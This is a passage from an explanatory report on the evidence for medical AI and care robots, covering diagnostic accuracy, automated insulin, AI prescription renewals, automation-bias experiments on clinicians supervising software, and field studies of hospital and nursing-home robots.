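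The miss rate also depends on what "normal" means. An old healed scar on the lung may be unremarkable in a man of 85 but need further review in a woman of 25. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is truly normal. A radiologist who reads the request form would recommend one, but software that analyses only the image lacks the information to do so.

If an X-ray is too poor to interpret, the safe design is to send it to a radiologist as though it were abnormal. Mistakes the software makes with high confidence are harder to catch. Hospitals usually find reporting errors by having one radiologist check another's work, and this check doesn't happen when no radiologist writes the report. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software called normal. With one miss in every few hundred normal reports, a hospital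 would have to sample thousands to measure the miss rate with any precision.

### Alarms that people wear

A fall detector monitors continuously, so even one with high specificity can produce many false alarms. Non-falls also have no natural count, so false alarms per day or month are a more useful measure than specificity. Suppose a woman falls twice a year, and her device detects 80% of falls and raises one false alarm a month. It will raise about 1.6 true alarms and 12 false ones a year, so roughly one alarm in eight will be real.

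Developers usually test fall detectors on healthy volunteers who fall onto mats. *Evaluation of accelerometer-based fall detection algorithms on real-world falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) tested 13 published methods on recordings of 29 real falls. On average, they detected 57% of the falls, much lower than the developers had reported. Over one day's recording from three people who were prone to falling, the methods produced between three and 85 false alarms. Modern watches must produce far fewer, because people would not wear them otherwise, but staged falls are still a poor guide to real ones, such as an old person sliding off a chair.

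The countdown on an Apple Watch lets the wearer check an alarm and cancel it if it is false before it reaches the emergency services. This works well for a tennis player who has dived for a ball, but less well for someone with dementia who doesn't understand why her wrist is buzzing. Many care recipients are more like the person with dementia.

Watches also warn of an irregular pulse, which can be a sign of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. In *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (2019), which Apple funded, Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues enrolled 419,297 Apple Watch users. The watch warned 2,161 of them, about 0.5%. The researchers mailed heart-monitoring patches to those who had a video consultation and did not need urgent care. Among the 450 who returned a usable patch, 34% had atrial fibrillation while wearing it. When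 the watch gave another warning during that time, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation in 84% of cases.

Atrial fibrillation comes and goes and may have stopped before the patch arrived, so the 34% does not mean that two warnings in three were false. Most of the people warned never returned a patch. The study also could not measure how many cases the watch missed, so someone who never receives a warning can't conclude much from that.

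### Insulin all day and night

Automated insulin delivery goes further than these systems because it acts on its own readings. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. A program estimates where the level is heading and sets the insulin dose, which a pump delivers. The next readings show the effect, and the cycle repeats.

One widely used program, Control-IQ, forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It raises the background flow of insulin if the forecast is above 8.9 millimoles per litre, lowers it below about 6.2, and stops it below 3.9. If the forecast passes 10, the program can also give 60% of the calculated correction dose, at most once an hour.

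The program is cautious because a pump can't take back insulin it has delivered, and too much can cause a seizure or death within hours, while moderately high blood sugar does its damage over years. The program therefore also reduces each new dose to account for insulin still active from earlier ones. If it loses contact with the sensor for long, it returns to a preset flow, which is less precise but doesn't require sensor readings. The wearer still has to announce meals and respond to alarms.

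Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested Control-IQ in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. They assigned 112 people to the automated system and 56 to a glucose sensor and insulin pump without automated control. The automated group's time in the target blood sugar range (3.9 to 10 millimoles per litre) rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference was about 2.6 hours a day. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar.

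One person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after a fault in the tubing set that carries insulin into the body. The program can increase the dose as blood sugar rises, but it cannot directly detect whether any insulin has reached the body. One case among 112 people is too few to give a reliable rate, but it shows a hazard that a better dosing program would not remove.

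This is stronger evidence than most of the diagnostic studies provide, because the researchers randomised people and measured what happened to them over six months. A study of sensitivity measures only whether a label was correct. However, the participants were at least 14 and most could manage the equipment themselves. A care home resident who forgets that she has eaten would need somebody else to manage it.

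### Advice and prescriptions from software

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

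When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases and recommended the right level of care in 56%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 45%, no better than the control group. They often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The exact scores are out of date because the models date from 2024 and newer ones are more capable. The participants were also only acting out an illness. But the gap between 95% and 35% is still a strong reason not to judge such a system by its examination results, since a frightened patient with a real headache may describe it no better than the participants did.

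Around the turn of 2026, Utah started a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose program renews prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The program checks the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The pilot excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections.

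Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports the company's claim that its program matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The company reviewed those cases itself. Deciding how to treat a new sore throat is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug. A trial of 500 cases could not support one founder's claim that the program is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

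The pilot's first results were less impressive. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The program would therefore have renewed about six of every 100 requests that a doctor would not have. Some of these disagreements may have been trivial. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small, so the state has begun an independent review.

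At that stage, doctors were still checking the program's decisions. Under the plan Becker's describes, they check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the program renews prescriptions in that class on its own. By the rule of three, even if those 250 renewals contained no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about one in 83. A 91% agreement rate would be a poor basis for removing the doctors, unless the independent review finds that the disagreements were mostly harmless.

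It is also unclear what information the program can access. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record. A patient may answer every question honestly without knowing that last month's blood test showed failing kidneys. Doctors on telehealth services often work without the full record too, but they can decide that a particular case requires it.

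### Is matching a clinician enough?

Matching a clinician's accuracy is a sensible minimum for a diagnostic that works alone, though companies often argue that it is enough. An average can hide which patients are misdiagnosed. NICE heard that Black and Asian people account for fewer than one in 200 of the UK's skin cancer diagnoses, so a program that missed every one of those cancers would lose less than half a percentage point of overall sensitivity and could still match a dermatologist. In two of the main studies of DERM, 0% and 1% of participants had black skin. The company's later data show no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small to rely on, so it asked for a second reader.

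DERM can also repeat the same error at every site. It is a fixed program, so it would probably misread a lesion in Oxford that it had misread in Kent. A patient who sees a second dermatologist gets a partly independent opinion, because dermatologists tend to miss different things. If DERM cleared 30% of the roughly 650,000 urgent referrals that England had in 2023/24, and 0.5% of the patients it cleared had cancer, it would send home about 975 people with cancer in a year. Dermatologists would miss some of these cancers too. Engineers can correct a shared fault everywhere at once, but somebody has to notice it first.

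NICE's assessors estimated that a professional's review could raise DERM's sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which would cut missed cancers by more than half. But according to NICE, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed in the NHS data from *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023), and most of those patients presumably had nothing seriously wrong. Clinicians who check software also make mistakes. Even so, using both may be the safest option, and accuracy studies that compare software alone with a clinician alone do not test it.

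The best argument for autonomous testing is that many patients would otherwise have no test. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a randomised trial in which young people with diabetes either had an autonomous eye test during a normal appointment or received a conventional referral. All of the first group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the second. Of those with an abnormal result, 64% saw an eye specialist, compared with 22% in the control group. At those rates, and with IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87%, about 56 of every 100 people with the disease would reach a specialist (0.87 × 0.64). Conventional referral would identify at most 22, even if the specialist missed no cases.

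This reply is convincing for retinal screening. A test that misses 13% of cases is far better than an appointment that most people don't attend, provided that people with ungradable photographs are referred and those with negative results come back for the next test. The reply is weaker for skin cancer in the NHS, where a dermatologist would usually look at the same photographs if the software didn't discharge the patient autonomously. About 120,000 people in 2023/24 waited longer than the 28-day standard to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out, and freeing dermatologists' time could help them. But NICE was unsure how much time DERM would free, because some of the patients it discharges have other skin conditions and would join the routine queue.

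## Experiments on supervision and trust

NICE wants a professional to check DERM's results for people with black or brown skin, and the FDA requires a trained supervisor for Aletta. Both safeguards work only if the person checking notices when the machine is wrong. Researchers can test this by including wrong advice in an experiment and counting how often people accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or miss its errors, because a machine produced it.

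*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, so experience reduced the problem but did not remove it. Clinics are unlikely to see the same figures, because the experimenters had invented the suggestions and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

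### How often wrong advice gets through

Nurses have taken part in fewer of these experiments than doctors. Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, recruited 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany. Participants judged from photographs whether moisture had softened the skin at the edge of chronic wounds. They assessed six photographs alone and then six with a program's recommendation, which was wrong half the time. Nobody had told them it could be wrong. Nurses agreed with the wrong recommendations 39% of the time and physicians 38%. No control group judged the same photographs without advice, so some of these errors would probably have happened anyway.

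The group's later paper, *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (2026), covers 223 physicians and nurses doing the same task, probably including many of the same people. The odds of a correct answer were ten times as high with a correct recommendation as with an incorrect one, so someone who was right half of the time with wrong advice would be right about 91% of the time with correct advice. Overall, participants did not clearly do better with the program than alone.

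An experiment at Ohio State University came closer to the work of supervising an automated alarm. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested people monitoring patients remotely. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients' vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. For some patients, the screen also showed an AI program's estimate of how likely an emergency was, notes on the relevant data, or both.

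AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that participants distinguished emergencies from stable patients 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than with no AI. With the most misleading predictions, they did 96% to 120% worse than with no AI, even though the vital signs that could have corrected them were on the same screen. A fall of more than 100% means they were more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

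Some other experiments found much smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of people interpreting X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reported an automation bias rate of about 7% among pathology experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue. *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, which seems to describe the same experiment, reports 28 experts. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, though the experts seemed to move closer to the AI's wrong estimate when hurried. With so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on frequency.

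*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the most reassuring figures, from a randomised trial of an AI program for lung pathology. The program was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). In 12 of those 120 (10%), the pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting the program's error.

If a program makes 23 errors in 1,000 results, supervisors who accept 39% of the errors, as the German nurses did, let about nine through. Supervisors who accept 10% let about two through. The comparison is rough because only the 39% includes mistakes that the nurses might have made without the program.

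One likely reason for the gap is that pathologists could check the advice more easily than the German nurses could. A pathologist has the whole slide to examine, while the nurses had only a photograph of a wound they couldn't touch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a program more when its output is harder to verify.

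The frequency of errors may also matter. Someone who has just seen 50 correct results may be less alert to an error in the next one than a participant whose advice is wrong half the time. Kücking and colleagues cite an experiment outside healthcare in which a reliable system and long experience with it increased trust and reduced performance. The lung pathologists did well even though errors were rare, but their trial was time-limited, and a ward supervisor may watch the same machine for years.

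It is hard to say how accurate a program has to be before a nurse can safely supervise it. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tried to calculate this with the formula

error rate = reliance × (1 − accuracy of the AI)

where reliance is the share of the program's recommendations that the nurse follows. For a novice nurse with a complex task, the program would have to be right at least 89% of the time to keep the error rate below 10%. In other words, the model assumes that the novice accepts about nine in ten of the program's errors. However, the data behind the reliance estimate came from online workers who were predicting the outcomes of speed dates. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative and says that researchers still need to test the model on nurses.

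### Training, explanations and warnings

Hospitals often respond to automation bias by training staff to question the software. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan in which all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

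If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the physicians lost about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. The trial can't show whether the course helped, since every participant took it, but it clearly wasn't enough. ChatGPT has improved since then, which makes errors rarer, but physicians wouldn't necessarily catch more of those that remain.

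Knowing the medical task may protect staff against wrong recommendations better than knowing about AI. In the German wound study, staff with certified wound care training accepted 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% among those without it. The difference remained after Kücking and colleagues adjusted for profession, age and each person's score on the first six photographs. However, they did not assign the training, and nurses who choose to take a wound care course may already be more careful. Care homes might buy such a program because they have no wound specialist, so the staff using it there may be more likely to accept its mistakes.

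Explanations have mostly failed to stop people from following wrong predictions. The notes on the Ohio screens pointed to data that didn't support the wrong prediction, but participants followed it anyway. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which may have drawn attention away from everything else. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a similar result from Jabbour and colleagues, who gave clinicians systematically biased recommendations and found that visual explanations did not remove the harm.

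Physicians can be misled by a program even when it cites its sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that answers dermatology questions with citations. The 46 physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the program's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 correct ones.

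In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the program's was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the program's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked convincing, so physicians who were already wavering may have rated the sources more generously. Still, a real reference next to a wrong answer could plausibly persuade a busy doctor not to read any further.

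One kind of warning has helped in a randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half.

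The true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the physicians received both warnings together, so it isn't clear which one worked. The researchers also planted the errors that the traffic light was meant to flag, and another model may well spot a planted error more easily than one it would have made itself. Real errors could resemble the shared sensor fault, with all four models wrong about the same patient and the light showing green.

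### Following a faulty robot

People can also defer to a robot that has just failed in front of them. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), had 40 people interact with a home companion robot that either worked properly or was visibly faulty. The robot then asked them to do odd things, such as throw away someone's unopened letters or pour orange juice into a plant pot. Participants rated the faulty robot less reliable and less trustworthy than the working one, but they were about as willing to do what it asked.

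*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot guided each of 26 participants to a room, guiding half of them badly. The researchers then staged a fire alarm with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although they could have left by the door they had entered through.

The participants in both experiments knew that researchers were in charge, and may have assumed that nobody would let a robot lead them into danger or destroy anything valuable. This is an obvious weakness, but a care home resident could reasonably make the same assumption about the staff. If a robot tells her to stand up, she might obey because she trusts the home, even if nobody has checked that her walking frame is within reach.

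Salem and colleagues' result also shows why researchers need to measure reliance, which is what people do when the machine is wrong, separately from the trust they report in a questionnaire. In Kücking and colleagues' 2026 paper, participants' stated trust in AI had no significant effect on their accuracy. Their 2024 paper did find that people who rated the program as more useful accepted more of its errors, so attitudes may play some part. But even if a survey shows that nurses are sceptical, a hospital can't conclude that they will overrule a faulty machine.

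People also adjust their reliance less than they should. Tajima cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which participants agreed with a program about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate, and about 82% of the time when told it was 95% accurate.

### One supervisor and three machines

The FDA allows one person to supervise up to three Alettas. Even a supervisor who never misses an error can attend to only one patient at a time. Suppose each of three machines needs attention a fraction p of the time, independently of the others. The probability that two or more need it at once is

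3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term is the probability that exactly two machines need attention, which can happen in three ways, and the second is the probability that all three machines do. For a patient who needs help, it matters more whether at least one of the other two machines also needs attention at that moment, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)².

| Time each machine needs attention | Two or more need it at once | Minutes in an eight-hour shift | Chance that a patient needing help has competition |
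|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | about 3 | 10% |
| 10% | 2.8% | about 13 | 19% |
| 20% | 10.4% | about 50 | 36% |

At 5%, one in ten patients who need the supervisor would still need her at the same time as another patient, even though the first figure looks negligible. Many of these overlaps would be harmless. If one patient is waiting for a cartridge of tubes and another has fainted, the supervisor can attend to the fainting patient first. An overlap is more serious if she is pressing on a bleeding arm when someone else faints.

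The formula fails if one fault can affect all the machines. With p at 5% and independent faults, all three need attention at once about one time in 8,000 (0.05³). If a network failure also stops all three machines 1% of the time, that rises to about one in 99, roughly 80 times as often, and the chance that two or more need attention rises from 0.7% to 1.7%. Having two supervisors share six machines would help when separate faults happen to overlap, but much less when one failure stops all six.

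Human causes can also make several machines need help at once. When a clinic opens late, the waiting room is full, patients are hurried and there are more mistakes with tubes in the same half hour. A hospital should therefore record how often its machines need help at the same time, because an average value of p would not show these clusters.

The calculation also assumes that the supervisor knows which machine needs her attention. This is reasonable when the machine detects its own problem and sounds an alarm. But if the machine is confidently wrong, as the AI program on the Ohio screens sometimes was, she has to notice the error by watching, and she can't watch three patients closely at once.

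### The care recipient as supervisor

The person being fed or dressed by a robot is often in the best position to notice a problem. But pressing a button before every mouthful is tiring, and may be impossible for someone who can't use their hands. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, describe an alternative they call implicit control, in which the robot acts by itself but adjusts to the person's natural behaviour.

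Users of the feeding robot WAFFLE wear glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone that touches the skin. These detect head movements, chewing and speech, and the robot holds the spoon back until the person seems ready. Researchers tested it on 15 people without motor impairments and two with them, and compared it with a robot that waited for an open mouth and one that fed at fixed intervals. Another feeding robot, CRAFTT, uses a camera to detect small changes in the face, head and gaze that may indicate discomfort. It then changes how fast the spoon approaches and how close it comes. Researchers tested CRAFTT on 26 people without impairments.

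In 11 of 15 comments about control with WAFFLE, and 13 of 15 with CRAFTT, participants described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond. One participant with a motor impairment felt in charge of the meal because the robot stopped when it should. All participants who commented on workload said that the systems reduced it. However, one WAFFLE user said that the robot sometimes missed that they were still chewing, so they had to stay vigilant, in effect supervising the robot while eating.

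Gupta and colleagues define a sense of control as the feeling that one's behaviour influences the robot. This feeling matters for dignity and comfort, but a person can feel in control right up until the robot misreads her. Only two of the 43 participants had motor impairments, and several of the researchers had helped to build the systems. CRAFTT compares each user's face with that user's own baseline, which sensibly allows for differences between people, but it would detect little change in a face that Parkinson's disease had made almost still. A robot of this kind therefore also needs a deliberate stop signal that its user can give, and someone else nearby in case she can't.

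Reminder robots depend even more on the care recipient. Menon points out in *Considering human/machine interactions* that designers often want such robots to help people do things for themselves. For example, the robot tells the user that the oven is on, and the user has to turn it off. If she ignores the robot or has switched it off, it protects nobody, however reliably it detects hot ovens.

People often stop listening when they are irritated. Menon cites a study of drivers who wanted the option to turn off an annoying speed warning even though they agreed that it would be helpful. She proposes that when a user seems to be losing patience, the robot should delay, soften or drop its less important messages so that the user still responds to the urgent ones. An experiment at Hertfordshire supported the link between a robot's social behaviour and people's willingness to respond to it, but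 this does not show that fewer reminders lead to fewer accidents.

Somebody also has to decide which messages are unimportant. Menon gives offers of food or drink as an example of what a robot could leave out. That is fine for many people, but an older woman who rarely feels thirsty may need the offer of a drink as much as the warning about the oven. If she has dementia and doesn't understand either message, making the robot more polite won't help, and the alert has to go to a carer who can act on it.

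### Whether supervision is worth relying on

Critics of human oversight can argue that it mostly provides false comfort. The Ohio participants could see the evidence and still followed the red bar. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The supervisor may also take the blame for an error she had little chance of catching.

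Too much confidence in human checks can do harm if it leads a hospital to accept a worse program. Suppose one program misses 2% of cases and a cheaper one misses 4%. The hospital buys the cheaper one because a nurse will check its results, but she catches only 40% of the misses. The hospital then misses 2.4% of cases, more than the better program would have missed without any checks.

Defenders of supervision can reply that many of these experiments put people in a poor position to supervise. The German participants didn't know that the advice could be wrong and couldn't examine the wound. People often did well when they had independent evidence to check. The lung pathologists, who had the slides, adopted few of the program's errors, and the dermatologists nearly always kept a right answer when they saw that the citations didn't support the program's answer. Supervision also prevents harms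 that accuracy studies don't measure, such as a fainting patient sliding off a chair.

The defenders are right that conditions matter, but the experiments made overruling the program easier than it may be on a ward. Participants only had to give a different answer, whereas a healthcare assistant may have to persuade a doctor, keep patients waiting and explain herself to a manager. A supervisor needs enough time to check, information that doesn't come from the machine, and the authority to stop it without asking anyone. If any of these is missing, a hospital shouldn't count the supervisor as a safeguard until it has measured how many errors she catches.

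Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and machines together, including cases in which the machine performs badly, and their own experiment shows that this is feasible with several hundred participants. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* suggests recording the clinician's first decision, the program's result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often a right answer becomes wrong. Chanda and colleagues' experiment worked much like this. In a busy clinic, someone would have to assess each case before seeing the result, which would use up part of the time the program was meant to save, though a random sample of cases might be enough.

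The thyroid review also describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI program's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. A supervisor who positions the patient or takes the picture can therefore cause the error she is supposed to catch.

*Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics* (Kim, 2026) makes the most detailed recent proposal for care robots. Kim wants nurses to set the limits of a robot's work before it reaches the ward, and divides tasks into four zones. A robot could carry supplies by itself if this involved no patient contact. It would need a nurse's confirmation before delivering something to a patient's room. It could give physical help, such as repositioning a patient, only after passing a series of checks. Only nurses and the clinical team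 would ever give medicines or make clinical decisions.

The nurses would train the robot in a virtual copy of their own ward by demonstrating tasks, correcting its movements, marking unsafe actions and deciding when it should stop and ask for help. Someone would have to sign off each stage before the robot moved on, and it would go back a stage if its performance got worse. Training the robot this way makes sensible use of what nurses know about their ward, such as which corridor is blocked at shift change. Kim also sets a strict limit by permanently excluding invasive procedures, which would presumably rule out Aletta.

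Nobody has tested the framework as a whole, and Kim describes it as a hypothesis. A test would have to cover the confirmation step, since a nurse who approves 50 deliveries a day could easily start pressing "yes" without looking. Kim proposes to judge the robot partly by questionnaires on how much nurses trust it. Given the experiments on faulty robots and wrong advice, it would be more useful to occasionally send a robot to the wrong room under controlled conditions and count how often the nurse stops it.

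## Robots and diagnostics in daily use: field studies, incidents and recalls

Trials and experiments show how a machine performs while researchers observe it. Evidence from daily use comes from what hospitals and care homes buy, how their staff find using it, and the problems people report.

Most robots that hospitals buy carry things. According to PYMNTS, HCA Florida JFK Hospital uses Relay Robotics machines to move specimens, medicines and equipment. Hancock Health in Indiana has extended its use of Arrive AI's specimen robots to an outpatient building. A medical assistant at Hancock's cancer centre used to make 10 to 15 trips a day to the laboratory, which took at least 90 minutes in total, according to Arrive AI.

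At launch, NEURA Robotics projected that one of its new bed movers would return more than 1,300 staff hours a year to patient care, or about three and a half hours a day. That forecast may not allow for the time staff spend rescuing a stuck robot. Serve Robotics expects between $200,000 and $400,000 a year from each hospital that runs Moxi, so its customers have a good reason to measure what they get, but few such measurements are public. Euro.cz's *Nedostatek sester ohrožuje zdravotnictví po celém světě* reports a claim by Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics company, that its Nurabot could cut nurses' workload by 20% to 30%, but adds that there are no precise figures yet on how effective hospital robots are.

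NEURA's robot moves only empty beds. These use the same corridors and lifts as occupied beds, so the company presumably already trusts the robot to steer a heavy object around people. With a patient on board, a drip line could catch on a door frame, or the patient could try to climb out or become seriously ill on the way to the operating theatre. A porter would notice, and the restriction suggests that NEURA isn't ready to rely on the robot in these situations. It may also reflect cost, because a robot that transports patients could need much more evidence before it went on sale. The choice of task is therefore only weak evidence about how safe contact care would be.

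Rovex, by contrast, has developed a robot meant to move patients by towing a hospital's existing beds and gurneys. The Robot Report shows it at Morton Plant Hospital in Clearwater, Florida.

### A robot platform in two German hospitals

German researchers tried a wider range of tasks with HoLLiE, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base. *HoLLiECares* (Schneider, Brünett and colleagues, 2024) describes how they chose the tasks with nursing staff. Nursing researchers wrote 14 scenarios, two hospitals revised and ranked them, and the group developed six, including pushing a wheelchair, walking with patients to examinations and leading exercises in bed.

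When a patient relearns to walk after an operation, one carer usually supports her while another follows with a wheelchair in case she needs to sit down. The robot HoLLiE was meant to take over the wheelchair while the first carer stayed with the patient. In simulation, it steered well through narrow corridors. At the hospital in Karlsruhe, the team used a light mannequin because a patient's weight would have put far more strain on the robot's arms. HoLLiE managed some curves, but the forces damaged its 3D-printed grippers and the researchers stopped the tests early.

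The arms were too stiff because their controller did not use the force sensors. A slight bump in the floor therefore jammed the mechanism while the planning software kept steering. Simulation can miss this fault because a simulated floor is flat unless someone adds bumps.

For the walk to an examination, the team built a forearm rest and wrote software that used the patient's pushing and pulling to estimate how fast she wanted to go. This also worked in simulation. In the hospitals, because of hardware and integration problems, the team tested only the basic functions, with a person driving the robot remotely. The arms could take a load of about 20 kilograms, but a patient who stumbled might put 80 kilograms on them. The robot and a patient could not fit through a doorway side by side. HoLLiE also could not catch a patient who fainted, or persuade one who changed her mind about the examination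 halfway there.

Patients were happy to walk with the robot. Some nurses had reservations, because patients often admit on these walks that they are frightened, and a nurse can respond to that fear.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that both tasks passed as proofs of concept, largely because the planning software worked. That is fair for a research project, but it would matter to a hospital that the robot did neither task autonomously with a patient. The difference between the simulated corridor and the real one is also a reason for caution about simulation evidence in general, since the planning software worked and the failures came from the arms, grippers and doorways.

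### Japanese nursing homes that bought robots

Japan has far more care robots in ordinary use. In a 2017 national survey of 857 nursing homes, analysed in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), 26% had at least one robot. Monitoring robots, which detect that a resident has fallen or left bed, were the most common type, in 14.9% of homes, so here too the most common machines did not touch residents. Only 7.7% had robots that help lift or transfer people, some of which carers wear.

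Three of the same researchers surveyed homes in early 2020 and again in 2022. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) found that robots were associated with more staff, less use of restraints and fewer pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying too long in one position. *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a commentary by the American technology think tank ITIF, puts the reduction at 26% for pressure ulcers and 7% for falls at night.

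These outcomes matter to residents, and the link to monitoring is plausible, because staff may see less need to restrain a resident if an alert tells them when she is getting up. But in their summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers also report that mobility robots, which help residents move about, were associated with more falls. The robots were not necessarily faulty, since a resident who walks more has more chances to fall. Still, an average across all types of robot could hide harm from one type.

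In the 2017 data, homes that had adopted robots were slightly larger than other homes, had slightly frailer residents, owned more equipment of other kinds and were more likely to employ a human resources manager. Good management might reduce pressure ulcers by itself, so comparing the two groups could be misleading. The table shows how misleading, using invented numbers in which robots have no effect. In this example, well-run homes have four pressure ulcers per 100 residents and badly run homes have eight, whether or not they own a robot.

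| | Well-run homes | Badly run homes | Average ulcers per 100 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought robots | 40 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Did not buy robots | 60 | 90 | 6.4 |

The homes with robots have 25% fewer pressure ulcers only because more of them are well run. Surveying homes twice lets researchers account for such differences if they already existed in 2020, but not if a new manager arrives in 2021, buys robots and also retrains the night staff. Lee and colleagues also had to adjust for the pandemic, which fell between the two surveys.

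Eggleston and colleagues tried to get round selection with a method based on subsidies. From 2015, some Japanese prefectures paid part of the price of a care robot, typically half, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). Some planned to subsidise many robots for each nursing home in their area, and others none. If the prefectures were otherwise alike, any difference in staffing between them should come from the extra robots. Economists call a factor used in this way an instrumental variable. In its simplest form, the calculation is

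effect of having a robot = difference in staffing / difference in share of homes with robots

Suppose that generous subsidies raised the share of homes with robots by 10 percentage points and average staffing by 2.6%. The estimated effect of having a robot would be 2.6% / 0.10, or 26%.

Homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff in a conventional comparison adjusted for size, residents and management. The subsidy method gave estimates of 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. All the increase was among "non-regular" staff, who have flexible contracts with fewer benefits and often work part-time. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of 12. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

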